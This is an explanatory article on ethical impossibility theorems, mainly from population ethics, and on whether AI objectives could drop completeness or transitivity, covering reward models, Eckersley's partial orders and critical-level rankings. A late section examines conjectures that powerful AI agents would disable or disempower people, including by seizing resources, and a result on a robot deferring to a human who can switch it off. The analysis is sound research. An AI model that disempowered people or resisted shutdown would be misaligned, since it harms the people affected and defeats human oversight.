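# Giving up completeness or transitivity to keep ethical axioms in AI objectives

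## Orderings, axioms and the designer's choice

An impossibility theorem in ethics is a proof that no ranking of outcomes can satisfy every principle on some list, even though each principle is hard to reject on its own. There are such theorems about voting, populations of different sizes and futures that never end. Many of the proofs assume that the ranking is complete, meaning that for any two options, either one is better or they are exactly equally good. They also assume that it is transitive, meaning that whenever X equals or beats Y, and Y equals or beats Z, X also equals or beats Z.

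The theorems matter for artificial intelligence because engineers usually define a system's goal as a function that assigns a number to each outcome, and a ranking by numbers is always complete and transitive. A designer who wants to keep the ethical principles might give up one of these properties instead. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, proposed giving up completeness in systems that make high-stakes decisions about human lives.

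### Rankings and principles

The relation "at least as good as" is enough to define the others. X is better than Y when the relation holds from X to Y but not from Y to X. The two are equally good when it holds in both directions.

Height gives a complete ranking of people because, of any two people, either one is taller or they are the same height. Preferences are often incomplete, sometimes harmlessly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes someone choosing among five objects who knows that she likes object A best. She doesn't need to rank the other four.

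Height is also transitive, but majority voting is not, as the Marquis de Condorcet found in the eighteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives an example in which a third of a group ranks three options x, y, z from best to worst, another third ranks them y, z, x, and the last third z, x, y. Two-thirds then favour x over y, two-thirds favour y over z, and two-thirds favour z over x, so the majority's ranking is circular.

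Acyclicity, a weaker condition than transitivity, requires that no chain of "better than" lead back to where it began. For example, a coffee drinker who dislikes sugar but cannot taste a single grain might compare a thousand cups, the first with no sugar and each later one with one grain more. Each cup is as good to her as its neighbour, yet the first is clearly better than the last, so her preferences are not transitive. They are still acyclic, because she only ever strictly prefers a cup with less sugar to one with more. Acyclicity is the property that matters most for choosing, because without it every option may be beaten by another, as in Condorcet's group. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (Sakamoto, 2025) cites Amartya Sen's result that acyclicity is necessary and sufficient for every finite set of options to contain at least one that no other option beats.

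The two ethical principles that come up most often are Pareto and anonymity. In the examples here, (5, 2) is an outcome in which Ann has welfare 5 and Ben has welfare 2. Under Pareto, one outcome is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for no one, so (5, 2) is better than (4, 2). Weak Pareto, a more cautious version, applies only when everyone gains. Under anonymity, swapping who gets which level of welfare makes an outcome neither better nor worse, so (5, 2) and (2, 5) are equally good.

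Together with transitivity, Pareto and anonymity rank some pairs that neither principle ranks alone. Pareto alone cannot rank (5, 2) above (1, 4), because Ben is worse off in (5, 2). But anonymity makes (1, 4) as good as (4, 1), and (5, 2) is better than (4, 1) for both people, so (5, 2) is also better than (1, 4). The principles do not rank (5, 2) against (3, 3), even if the numbers are swapped. A ranking that contains only what Pareto and anonymity imply is therefore transitive and satisfies both in full, but leaves some pairs unranked. To complete it, a designer needs a further ethical view. Adding up welfare favours (5, 2), while giving priority to the worst-off favours (3, 3).

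Writers on AI commonly use "partial order" loosely, to mean a transitive ranking that may leave pairs unranked. Mathematicians call this a preorder or quasi-ordering, and keep "partial order" for rankings in which no two distinct options tie.

### Gaps, ties and missing knowledge

Two options form a gap when neither is better and they are not equally good. A gap looks much like a tie, since neither option is better in a tie either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the standard example for telling them apart, which comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slight improvement to the legal career, such as slightly higher pay, would make it better than the clarinettist's, but it does not seem to.

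Ruth Chang named this the small improvement argument, and it can be applied mechanically as a test. The test takes two options, X and Y, neither better than the other, and a third, X+, that is slightly better than X. If X and Y were equal, X+ would be better than Y, so if it is not, X and Y form a gap. In the ranking by Pareto and anonymity, (5, 2) and (2, 5) are tied, because raising (5, 2) to (5.1, 2) makes it better than (2, 5). But (3.1, 3.1) is no better than (5, 2), so (3, 3) and (5, 2) form a gap.

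The test relies on transitivity. A coffee drinker might notice only differences of a hundred grains or more. To her, a cup with 150 grains is as good as one with 100, and a cup with 50 is better than the one with 150 but not better than the one with 100. She can compare every pair of cups, so her preferences have no gaps, but she fails the test because they are not transitive.

It is harder to tell whether an apparent gap is only ignorance. Perhaps one career really is better and nobody can tell which. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, give small numerical examples of gaps that are only ignorance and gaps that are not. In an example of ignorance, an analyst scores options on three criteria and has learned only that a client prefers (0, 0, 2) to (0, 4, 0). If scores on which two options agree make no difference, the analyst can infer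 that the client also prefers (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0), but cannot tell how the client compares (1, 1, 1) with (0, 2, 2). The client may well have a view, and asking her would settle it.

In their other example, two options can't be ranked even though everything about the rule and the options is known. X counts as at least as good as Y if it does at least as well on two of the three criteria, unless Y is ahead by 2 or more on some criterion, which acts as a veto. Under this rule, neither (0, 0, 2) nor (1, 1, 0) is at least as good as the other. The first wins on only one criterion. The second wins on two, but it is vetoed because the first is ahead by 2 on the third.

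Some philosophers deny that "better than" leaves any gaps of this second kind. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, argue from the logic of comparative words that if two things can be assessed for goodness at all, one is at least as good as the other. They rely partly on the principle that if X is good and Y is not good, X is better than Y. Under that principle, the two members of any gap would have to be both good or both not good. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reply to the arguments from that principle. Others attribute apparent gaps to the vagueness of "better", or to parity, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. For a designer, the answer determines what a gap means and whether further inquiry could close it, but the mathematics of a ranking with gaps is the same either way.

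### Why ordinary objective functions have neither gaps nor cycles

If outcomes are ranked by a function u that assigns each one a real number, the ranking is complete and transitive. It is complete because, of any two real numbers, one is larger or they are equal. It is transitive because if u(X) is at least u(Y) and u(Y) is at least u(Z), then u(X) is at least u(Z). A designer who uses such a function therefore treats every pair of outcomes as comparable without having decided that they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a ranking can exactly match the order of such a function only if it is complete and transitive.

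A function can agree with every ranking in a partial order and still add others. Total welfare respects Pareto and anonymity in the case of Ann and Ben, but it also ranks (5, 2) above (3, 3), which neither principle supports.

Current methods for training language models build in the same structure. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and engineers fit a reward model to their choices. The reward model gives each answer a single number. Engineers commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person picks x over y is σ(r(x) − r(y)), where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) (*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, 2026). *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that no such model can represent a cycle of majorities.

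For example, two-thirds of Condorcet's group pick x over y, which requires r(x) − r(y) = ln 2. The other two pairs require r(y) − r(z) = ln 2 and r(z) − r(x) = ln 2. The left-hand sides add up to 0 and the right-hand sides to about 2.08, so no rewards satisfy all three equations. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward, which turns the cycle in the data into a three-way tie.

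Rewards also fail to represent gaps in preferences. If people split evenly between X and Y, and evenly between X+ and Y, then all three must get the same reward to match those splits, even if nearly everyone picks X+ over X. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more generally that both rewards and utility functions assume away incompleteness that comes from incommensurable values.

The loss starts even earlier, when the data is collected. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, observe that annotators must pick one of two answers and cannot reply that they are incomparable. Someone who has to choose between answers she cannot compare may choose differently next time, and she will then look irrational to the system learning from her. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) concludes that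 records of choices cannot reveal a person's values where she has no preference.

Engineers can build a preference model that gives up transitivity and keeps completeness. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* describes one, the General Preference Model, which represents each answer by a list of numbers and scores pairs of answers directly. The score of x against y is always the negative of the score of y against x. Preferences can form cycles under this model, so they need not be transitive, but they are complete because every pair gets a score that is positive, negative or zero.

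### What a designer can do when principles clash

Sakamoto retells a small case from the philosopher Larry Temkin that illustrates a clash. There are three possible people and three possible outcomes, and in each outcome one of the people never exists.

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 2 | 1 | absent |
| v | 1 | absent | 2 |
| w | absent | 2 | 1 |

Under what seems a natural extension of Pareto, one outcome is better than another if someone is better off in it and nobody who exists in both is worse off. Only Person 1 exists in both u and v, and does better in u, so u is better than v. By the same reasoning, v is better than w because of Person 3, and w is better than u because of Person 2.

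The designer has four options: drop or narrow a principle, accept an unwelcome conclusion, allow gaps in the ordering, or allow cycles in it. Eckersley notes that having the system learn its objective from people does not add a fifth option if it still learns a complete ordering.

The extended Pareto principle seems mistaken here, and narrowing it looks attractive, because each of the three outcomes contains one person at 2 and one at 1, so anonymity, applied to possible people, makes them equally good. But Sakamoto shows that a far more cautious extension also fails. One of the examples is a cycle of eight outcomes with four possible people. At every step, three of the four do better, and the fourth is absent from one of the two outcomes being compared. To be safe, a designer would have to restrict Pareto to outcomes with the same population, and it then could not be used to compare policies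 that affect who will be born.

Alternatively, she can assign a fixed value to not existing and accept the consequences. In Temkin's case, the totals are then equal and the circle disappears. But if the value is low, an enormous population of lives barely above it ranks higher than a smaller, very happy one. If the value is high, a large population of good lives just below it ranks lower than a single life exactly at it. This option overlaps with the previous one, because accepting a repellent conclusion means rejecting any principle that rules it out.

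Temkin's own response is to allow cycles. This keeps every verdict, but whichever of u, v and w the system picks, another is better. Sen recommended allowing gaps, which leaves some of the pairs unranked. Changing a rule can turn a cycle into gaps. Without its veto, the three-criteria rule from Cailloux and Destercke ranks (2, 0, 1) above (1, 2, 0), (1, 2, 0) above (0, 1, 2), and (0, 1, 2) above (2, 0, 1). Restoring the veto blocks all three comparisons and leaves every pair unranked.

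Gaps do not make the principles compatible, though. Sakamoto's theorem about the cautious extension of Pareto assumes only acyclicity, so it covers rankings with gaps too. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (Sakamoto 2025) proves another result of this sort, about aggregation, without using completeness. To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose six people have welfare 0 and 108 have welfare 100. Suppose also that giving a very poor person 10 is worth taking 1 from every rich person, however many there are, and that giving 5 each to three people is worth taking 2 from one. Applying the first rule once for each poor person brings the poor to 10 and the rich to 94. Each poor person then gives up 2 six times, and each time three rich people who have not yet gained from this second rule receive 5 each. The poor end at −2 and the rich at 99. Every step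 led to something at least as good, so by transitivity the end is at least as good as the start. But everyone is worse off, which violates weak Pareto.

A partial order can escape this only by leaving unranked a pair that one of the principles requires it to rank, though it need not rank that pair the opposite way. A designer needs to know whether a principle with such exceptions is still satisfied or merely not contradicted, and whether allowing gaps has smaller drawbacks than the other three options. Sakamoto objects that a ranking with gaps often leaves it unclear why some pairs are comparable and others are not, and that under standard assumptions it may rank almost nothing when populations differ. An agent with such a ranking must also act when it faces options it cannot rank, and choose between risky options. It may be open to a money pump, a series of choices, each allowed by its preferences,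 that leaves it with something worse than it could have kept.

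## Turning an impossibility theorem into a partial order

Population ethics studies how to rank outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. One of its impossibility theorems can be proved with only three populations. Welfare is measured over a whole life, and a life with welfare 0 is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it.

| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
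|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Q | 10 people at 101 and 990 people at 1 | 2,000 | 2 |
| R | 1,000 people at 3 | 3,000 | 3 |

The case is a version of the Mere Addition Paradox, which the philosopher Derek Parfit devised. Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, derives the contradiction from three principles, each of which applies when nothing else of moral importance differs:

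- Dominance Addition: if A and B are equally large and everyone in B is better off than everyone in A, then B plus any number of further people with positive welfare is better than A.
- Non-Anti-Egalitarianism: a perfectly equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size whose average welfare is lower.
- Quality: at least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare is better than every population in which welfare is positive but very low.

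Under Dominance Addition, Q is better than P, because Q has ten people at 101 where P has ten at 100, and Q's other 990 people have lives worth living. Under Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, R is better than Q, because both have 1,000 people and R's welfare is equally distributed and higher on average. By transitivity, R is then better than P. But under Quality, P is better than R if P is one of the excellent populations that Quality refers to.

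Adding enough people produces the same cycle from any excellent starting population, however good. If n people at level h are raised to h + 1 and m people are added at 1, the resulting population has a lower average than n + m people at 3 whenever m is greater than n(h − 2)/2. For ten people at 100, that means adding more than 490 people, and for a billion people at 1,000, more than 499 billion.

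Quality is meant to rule out what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any perfectly equal population with very high welfare, some population with very low positive welfare is better. Ranking by total welfare leads to this conclusion, since R has the highest total and P the lowest. Ranking by average welfare avoids it but puts Q below P, which violates Dominance Addition. Arrhenius's Maximax rule ranks populations only by the welfare of their best-off person. It puts Q first, P second and R last, which violates Non-Anti-Egalitarianism. Each of these complete rankings satisfies two of the principles and violates one.

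Like Sakamoto's theorem about aggregation, the derivation uses transitivity but not completeness. Giving up completeness alone therefore does not avoid the impossibility, because the three principles themselves require a ranking for each of the three pairs.

### Theorems from weaker principles

All three principles are open to dispute. An egalitarian can object to Q because it is so unequal, and some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius chose these principles because they make the proof short. His other proofs assume less, and the one in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) uses five conditions that are much harder to reject.

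| Condition | What it requires, roughly |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian Dominance | If two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is better. |
| General Non-Extreme Priority | For some number n, giving n people excellent lives instead of barely good ones is at least as good as giving one person a slight benefit. |
| Non-Elitism | A slight loss to one of the best-off can be made up for by raising enough of the worst-off to the same level. |
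| Weak Non-Sadism | For some number of lives at some negative level, adding any number of people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding those lives. |
| Weak Quality Addition | For some number of terrible lives, adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones plus any number of barely good ones. |

None of these conditions rules out the Repugnant Conclusion. Weak Quality Addition rules out a worse conclusion, that a great many lives barely worth living can make up for any amount of horrible suffering. Total utilitarianism, the view that more total welfare is always better, violates this condition. Arrhenius defines a ranking of populations as a transitive relation that need not be complete, so this theorem also covers incomplete rankings.

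The proof assumes that a finite number of slight steps can connect an excellent life with a terrible one. The philosophers Teruji Thomas and Erik Carlson have challenged this assumption. If no amount of mild pleasure could make up for the loss of love or autonomy, a chain of slight losses might never lead from an excellent life to a poor one. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, reply that shifting the probabilities in a lottery over lives can make the lottery worse by as little as one likes.

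### Eckersley's case against total orders

Eckersley, a computer scientist then at the Partnership on AI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, applied these theorems to machine learning in a paper posted at the end of 2018 and revised in 2019. He argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not use a total order (his term for a complete and transitive ranking) as their objective.

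His examples are autonomous weapons, software that assesses the risk posed by criminal defendants, systems that allocate doctors' time and laboratory tests, and open-ended AI that acts without its designers' input. He has little interest in trolley problems for self-driving cars, which he thinks almost never arise. Governments already use formulas for some trade-offs involving people's lives. The US Environmental Protection Agency puts a price on a statistical life, and Britain's National Health Service counts life-years weighted by their quality. The theorems apply to any AI system that implements either formula.

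The argument is weaker for narrow systems than Eckersley suggests. P, Q and R matter only for systems whose decisions affect who will exist, and software that schedules a fixed list of patients never has to compare populations of different sizes. Eckersley points out that medical allocation also affects fertility. He expects similar theorems wherever objectives such as freedom, knowledge and fairness compete, and research on fairness in risk scores has already produced some.

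One way to keep a total order is to mix the competing objectives at a fixed exchange rate. Eckersley objects that any rate between total and average welfare stops making sense when the population grows. Suppose a designer scores each population by its total welfare plus 30 times its average. P then scores 4,000, Q 2,060 and R 3,090. At these small population sizes, P beats R, as Quality requires, but it also beats Q, which violates Dominance Addition. Larger populations lead to the Repugnant Conclusion, because 10,000 people at welfare 3 score 30,090 and so beat P.

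A designer could also accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, as some philosophers do. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a conclusion into a powerful system while ethicists are so uncertain and there is no political consensus. His argument is about who gets to decide, and it would hold even if the Repugnant Conclusion were true.

The response most familiar to engineers is to let the system learn its objective from people, which *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) says remains the dominant approach. The theorems still apply if the learned objective is a total order, and Eckersley adds that they apply at every stage of training. The people giving feedback also hold the conflicting principles, so the conflict appears in their answers.

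Suppose that in a survey, 90% of annotators prefer Q to P, 80% prefer R to Q, and 60% prefer P to R. Each majority follows one of the three principles. If every pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards rank each option by the sum of its win shares against the other two. R gets 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, Q gets 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, and P gets 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. The reward model therefore ranks R above P, although most annotators preferred P to R. The resulting ranking violates Quality, the principle with the smallest majority, even though nobody decided to give it up.

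Some critics of preference-based training would instead align systems with the norms of a social role, such as those of a good doctor. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* objects that these norms can also leave options incommensurable. Replacing preferences with norms does not help unless the system can also represent options as incommensurable.

Eckersley proposes building the uncertainty into the objective. When an annotator cannot say which of two options is better, existing systems treat this as a lack of information or as a sign that she finds the options about equally good. He adds a third interpretation, that she is torn between objectives that cannot be measured on a common scale. This uncertainty can be represented as a partial order or as a probability distribution over total orders. For each representation, he proves that the theorems imply a minimum amount of uncertainty in the system.

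### Why one gap is not enough

Eckersley calls a principle "uncertainly satisfied" when it requires X to be at least as good as Y, but the ranking leaves the two unranked instead of placing Y above X. Ideally, a designer would need only one such exception. She might keep Dominance Addition and Non-Anti-Egalitarianism in full and leave only P and R unranked.

But then Q is better than P and R is better than Q, so by transitivity R is better than P. This ranks the pair she wanted to leave unranked, and in the way that Quality forbids. Leaving a different pair unranked does not help, because the other two comparisons always imply a ranking for it.

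The proof for a cycle of any length works the same way. Let the outcomes be w₁, w₂, …, wₙ. The principles require each outcome to be at least as good as the one before it, and w₁ to be at least as good as wₙ.

1. Suppose that the only gap is between wₙ and w₁.
2. All the other requirements hold, so w₂ is at least as good as w₁, w₃ is at least as good as w₂, and so on up to wₙ.
3. By transitivity, wₙ is at least as good as w₁.
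4. In a gap, neither option is at least as good as the other, so wₙ and w₁ do not form a gap after all.

A circle has no natural starting point, so the argument applies to a single gap anywhere in it. At least two of the requirements must therefore be given up.

Eckersley writes every requirement as "at least as good as", but for the original contradiction to hold, at least one link in the circle must be "better than". Otherwise, a ranking on which all n outcomes were equally good would satisfy every requirement, and there would be no impossibility. In the case of P, Q and R, all three links are "better than", while in Arrhenius's theorem from five conditions, only Egalitarian Dominance is.

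Two gaps are enough to break a single cycle into two chains, and populations in one chain don't have to be ranked against those in the other. Arrhenius had earlier considered placing cyclical cases outside the scope of moral theory, but Eckersley notes that this gives up more than necessary. With three populations, two gaps leave one population unranked against both of the others. The table shows the three possibilities alongside the complete rankings.

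| Ranking | Dominance Addition | Non-Anti-Egalitarianism | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| By total: R, Q, P | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| By average: P, R, Q | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
| By best-off person: Q, P, R | satisfied | violated | satisfied |
| Q above P, R unranked | satisfied | uncertain | uncertain |
| R above Q, P unranked | uncertain | satisfied | uncertain |
| P above R, Q unranked | uncertain | uncertain | satisfied |

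Gaps in the ranking therefore have a drawback even by Eckersley's own count. A complete ranking here satisfies two principles and violates one, while a partial order satisfies one and leaves two uncertain. His case depends on the view that leaving two principles uncertain is better than violating one.

The ranking will also have many more gaps, because the principles apply to far more than three populations. If a designer keeps Q above P and leaves R unranked, she must also leave unranked a population of 1,000 people at 2.5, which forms another circle with P and Q.

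The proof counts links in the circle, and one principle may supply several of them. In *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* (2022), Arrhenius examines a longer route to the Repugnant Conclusion where this matters. It begins with a population at 100. The first step raises everyone to 101 and adds people at 95, which is an improvement under Dominance Addition. The second step puts everyone at 99, which is an improvement under Inequality Aversion if enough people gain. Repeating the two steps at lower and lower levels eventually leads to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living.

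Parfit proposed a gap at each of the equalising steps. This keeps Dominance Addition and Quality in full, and every gap is an exception to Inequality Aversion. A designer can thus choose to sacrifice one principle repeatedly instead of two principles once each. The resulting gaps are odd, because the ranking cannot count it as an improvement when the best-off drop from 101 to 99 and everyone else rises from 95 to 99. Arrhenius objects that even if such a gap is plausible when few people gain, it should disappear when enough people gain.

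### Probabilities in place of gaps

In Eckersley's other model, every candidate ordering is complete, but the system is unsure which is right, so it has a probability distribution over total orders. The probability that X is better than Y is the combined probability of the orders that rank X above Y. He leaves out ties for simplicity.

Within this model a principle is no longer simply satisfied or violated. It has some probability of being violated, and Eckersley proves that these probabilities cannot all be small. In a cycle of n links, at least one link fails with probability 1/n or more. There is a short way to see why:

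1. No total order satisfies every link of the cycle, so each order in the distribution fails at least one.
2. The expected number of failed links is therefore at least 1.
3. That expected number is the sum of the n separate probabilities of failure.
4. If each were below 1/n, the sum would be below 1, so at least one of them is 1/n or higher.

Eckersley reaches the same bound by balancing the links' failure probabilities. If the first n − 1 links each hold with probability z, they all hold together with probability at least 1 − (n − 1)(1 − z), and whenever they do, the last link fails. Raising z makes the first links more likely to hold but raises the minimum probability that the last one fails. The best compromise is z = (n − 1)/n, where every link fails with probability 1/n.

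With P, Q and R, a system can reach the bound exactly. Suppose it ranks by total, by average or by the best-off person, with probability 1/3 each. Each of these orders violates a different principle, so each principle fails with probability 1/3. No distribution can bring all three below 1/3.

The example also shows that using the probabilities carelessly can lead to intransitive preferences. Two of the three orders put Q above P, two put R above Q, and two put P above R, so a system that always favours the option more likely to be better would have cyclic preferences, as Condorcet's voters did. A learned model can make a related mistake. If it outputs 0.9 for each of the three comparisons, no distribution over total orders matches its outputs, because the lowest of the three probabilities can be at most 2/3. Eckersley would count such a system as having intransitive preferences, whatever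 form its outputs take.

The bound weakens as the cycle gets longer. In a cycle of 100 links, each link may hold with probability 0.99, which makes each look nearly certain. Counting principles instead of links gives a better measure. Every total order violates at least one principle, so if m principles supply all the links, at least one principle has a probability of 1/m or more of being violated somewhere. Arrhenius's five conditions generate very long chains, but at least one of the five must still have a violation probability of 1/5 or more.

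Arrhenius and Stefánsson discuss a proposal by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz that gaps come in degrees. Several preference orderings may be reasonable, and X is "almost better" than Y if nearly all of them favour X. The arithmetic of a long chain of such steps resembles that of Eckersley's nearly certain steps, with shares of reasonable orderings in place of probabilities. The proposal would explain why each step towards the Repugnant Conclusion seems right, since people mistake "almost better" for "better". Arrhenius and Stefánsson reply that if all reasonable orderings but one favour an option, plausibly one ought to choose it. The argument for the Repugnant Conclusion could then be restated in terms of what one ought to choose.

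### What an uncertainly satisfied principle rules out

If a principle requires X to be at least as good as Y and the ranking leaves the two uncompared, the ranking still rules out Y being better than X. Satisfying the principle uncertainly therefore means fully satisfying a weaker one, which requires only that X not be worse than Y. The two principles are equivalent in a complete ranking but can differ in an incomplete one, so the exact wording of a principle matters once gaps are allowed.

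For example, a ranking could put R above Q and leave P unranked against both. Q is then not worse than P, which satisfies a cautious version of Dominance Addition. R is better than Q, as Non-Anti-Egalitarianism requires. R is not better than P, so this case does not support the Repugnant Conclusion. The ranking fully satisfies all three conditions. No complete ranking could, because "not worse than" would then mean "at least as good as", which would make R better than P. This is a better argument for gaps than the count of satisfied and uncertain principles, but it helps only a designer who accepts the weaker "not worse than" wording.

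Avoiding the reverse verdict is a weak requirement, since a ranking that compares nothing with anything satisfies every principle uncertainly. Parfit for a time considered a less extreme view, on which populations of different sizes are never precisely comparable. If a ranking leaves all such pairs unranked, it uncertainly satisfies both Dominance Addition and Quality in every case. But as Arrhenius and Stefánsson point out, a mostly miserable Stone Age population would then not be worse than a much larger one living in great luxury. How many comparisons a ranking still makes matters more than how many principles it satisfies only uncertainly.

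A gap also means that the principle has little effect on what the system does. If the system may pick either option in a gap, it may pick P over Q every time, just as it would if its designer had rejected Dominance Addition. The principle affects the system's choices only if the system handles gaps in some special way, such as by asking a person.

Where the gaps go can also affect principles that played no part in the original theorem. Arrhenius and Stefánsson show this for a designer who makes an exception to Dominance Addition because she cares about equality. In an example with invented numbers, K is ten people at 50, L is ten people at 52 and ten at 90, and M is twenty people at 51. L is larger than K and everyone in it is better off than anyone in K, but it is unequal, so she leaves K and L unranked. M seems at least as good as K, since it is just as equal and everyone in it is better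 off. If L were better than M, then by transitivity it would also be better than K, and the two would not be unranked. So L is not better than M, even though L and M are the same size and everyone in L is better off than anyone in M.

She has now lost a verdict that even weak Pareto, applied without regard to who the people are, would support. She could avoid this by denying that M is at least as good as K, for example by setting a high enough critical level, the welfare above which an extra person makes an outcome better. She could also stop appealing to equality and leave a gap in the ranking only where everyone in the original population has an excellent life and some of the added people do not. That reason does not apply to K and L, so L could be better than K and the problem would not arise. Arrhenius and Stefánsson find it strange to accept that reason while dismissing a concern for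 equality. Either way, the designer needs a rule that generates the gaps, because placing them one at a time does not show which other verdicts they will affect.

### Moral certainty and the disempowerment of others

Eckersley ends with two conjectures about powerful agents and instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would find some of the same intermediate steps useful, including taking power away from others. He suspects that moral certainty drives this convergence, because anyone who might act otherwise is an obstacle to an agent that is sure how events should unfold. An agent that is unsure has more reason to tolerate them. He sees the same pattern in human politics, where totalitarian movements have often claimed moral certainty.

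Eckersley's totalitarian convergence conjecture is that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will try to disable or disempower other agents in all or almost all cases. He allows for exceptions when a designer has tuned the objective very finely to protect everyone else, but doubts that this is possible. His pluralistic non-convergence conjecture is that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not try to disable or disempower other agents unless those agents probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

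Eckersley proves neither, and no later proof or refutation seems to exist. Later papers have paid more attention to his impossibility argument. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats it in a survey of reasons to doubt that people can control advanced AI, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* lists him among the critics of the preference-based approach.

The conjecture about uncertain agents has a weak point in its exception for people who threaten a wide range of objectives. Uncertainty restrains an agent only where its candidate objectives disagree, and money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any objective. An agent unsure whether to rank by total, by average or by the best-off person might find that all three favour its taking control of resources that people now hold. People who resisted would then fall under the exception, and the conjecture would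 permit the agent to disempower them.

Benavoli and colleagues prove a related result about a game in which a robot can act at once, defer to a human who may switch it off, or do nothing. If the human is fully rational, the robot always stays under her supervision. If she makes mistakes, it does so only if it represents its own uncertainty about what she wants. This supports Eckersley's hunch that certainty is dangerous, but it falls well short of his conjecture, because it shows that uncertainty is necessary for deference to a fallible human, not that it is sufficient. The robot is also unsure about something the human knows and can tell it, whereas nobody can tell Eckersley's agent how to rank P, Q and R.

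## Ranking by agreement among several value functions

A designer can generate all the gaps in a ranking from one rule instead of placing them one at a time. She picks a set of value functions, each of which gives every outcome a number, and counts X as at least as good as Y only if every function gives X at least as high a number as Y. Economists call the result a multi-utility ranking. X is better than Y if it is at least as good and at least one function gives it a higher number. The two are equally good if every function gives them the same number, and they form a gap if one function gives X a higher number and another gives Y a higher number.

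Such a ranking is always transitive, because the order that each function gives is transitive.

Of the three populations in the Mere Addition Paradox, P has ten people at welfare 100, Q has ten at 101 and 990 at 1, and R has 1,000 at 3. Total welfare ranks them R, Q, P, and average welfare ranks them P, R, Q. The two functions agree only that R is better than Q, which leaves gaps between P and each of the others. Adding a function can't close these gaps, but it can open new ones. If the designer adds the welfare of the best-off person as a third function, which ranks them Q, P, R, the three functions don't agree on any pair.

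Suppose a principle requires X to be better than Y. The ranking fully satisfies the principle if every function ranks X higher, satisfies it uncertainly if the functions disagree, and violates it if every function ranks Y higher. Using several functions therefore protects a principle only where at least one of them satisfies it.

### Lotteries and the axioms

For outcomes without risk, the method requires only transitivity, because every partial order is a multi-utility ranking. The proof uses one function for each outcome Z, equal to 1 for outcomes at least as good as Z and 0 for all others. If X is at least as good as Y, then by transitivity X is at least as good as everything that Y is at least as good as, so no function ranks Y above X. If X is not at least as good as Y, the function for Y ranks Y above X, because it gives Y a 1 and X a 0.

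The method is more demanding for lotteries, where one counts as at least as good as another only if its expected value is at least as high under every function. This expected multi-utility ranking follows from most of the usual axioms of expected utility theory.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem derives a single utility function from axioms that include completeness, although they called that axiom "very dubious". In 1962, Robert Aumann studied what happens without completeness. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, credits Aumann and, later, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok (2004) with axioms that lead to a set of utility functions instead of one. Nau also covers agents with incomplete beliefs, which requires adding a set of probability distributions.

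Two axioms do most of the work:

- Strong independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes how they compare.
- Mixture continuity: if a lottery that gives X with some probability and Y otherwise is better than Z however small the probability of X, then Y is at least as good as Z.

Mixture continuity rules out giving one value absolute priority over another. If any chance of saving a life, however small, were better than a guaranteed gain in comfort, the axiom would imply that even a zero chance of saving a life is at least as good as that gain.

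Every expected multi-utility ranking satisfies both axioms. The reverse holds when there are finitely many outcomes, but McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) found in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* that it can fail when there are too many. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok had avoided the problem with a stronger continuity axiom. Under that axiom, if each lottery in one converging sequence is at least as good as the corresponding lottery in another, the limit of the first sequence must be at least as good as the limit of the second. McCarthy and colleagues instead add a condition called countable domination, which requires, roughly, a countable list of differences in value such that every other difference is at most a finite multiple of one on the list.

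### A range of critical levels

The axioms don't tell a designer which functions to use. For populations of different sizes, the best-known set comes from critical-level utilitarianism, which Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed in 1984. It values a population at

V(c) = the sum, over everyone in it, of (welfare − c),

where c is the critical level. If c is 0, this is total utilitarianism. According to Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *The structure of critical sets*, Blackorby and Donaldson suggested replacing the single level with an interval in 1992, after the philosopher John Broome objected that a single level is hard to identify and justify. The result is critical-band utilitarianism, on which one population is at least as good as another of a different size only if V(c) is at least as high for every c in the band. For populations of the same size, c makes no difference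 and the higher total wins.

For the three populations, V(c) is 1,000 − 10c for P, 2,000 − 1,000c for Q, and 3,000 − 1,000c for R.

| c | P | Q | R | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | R, Q, P |
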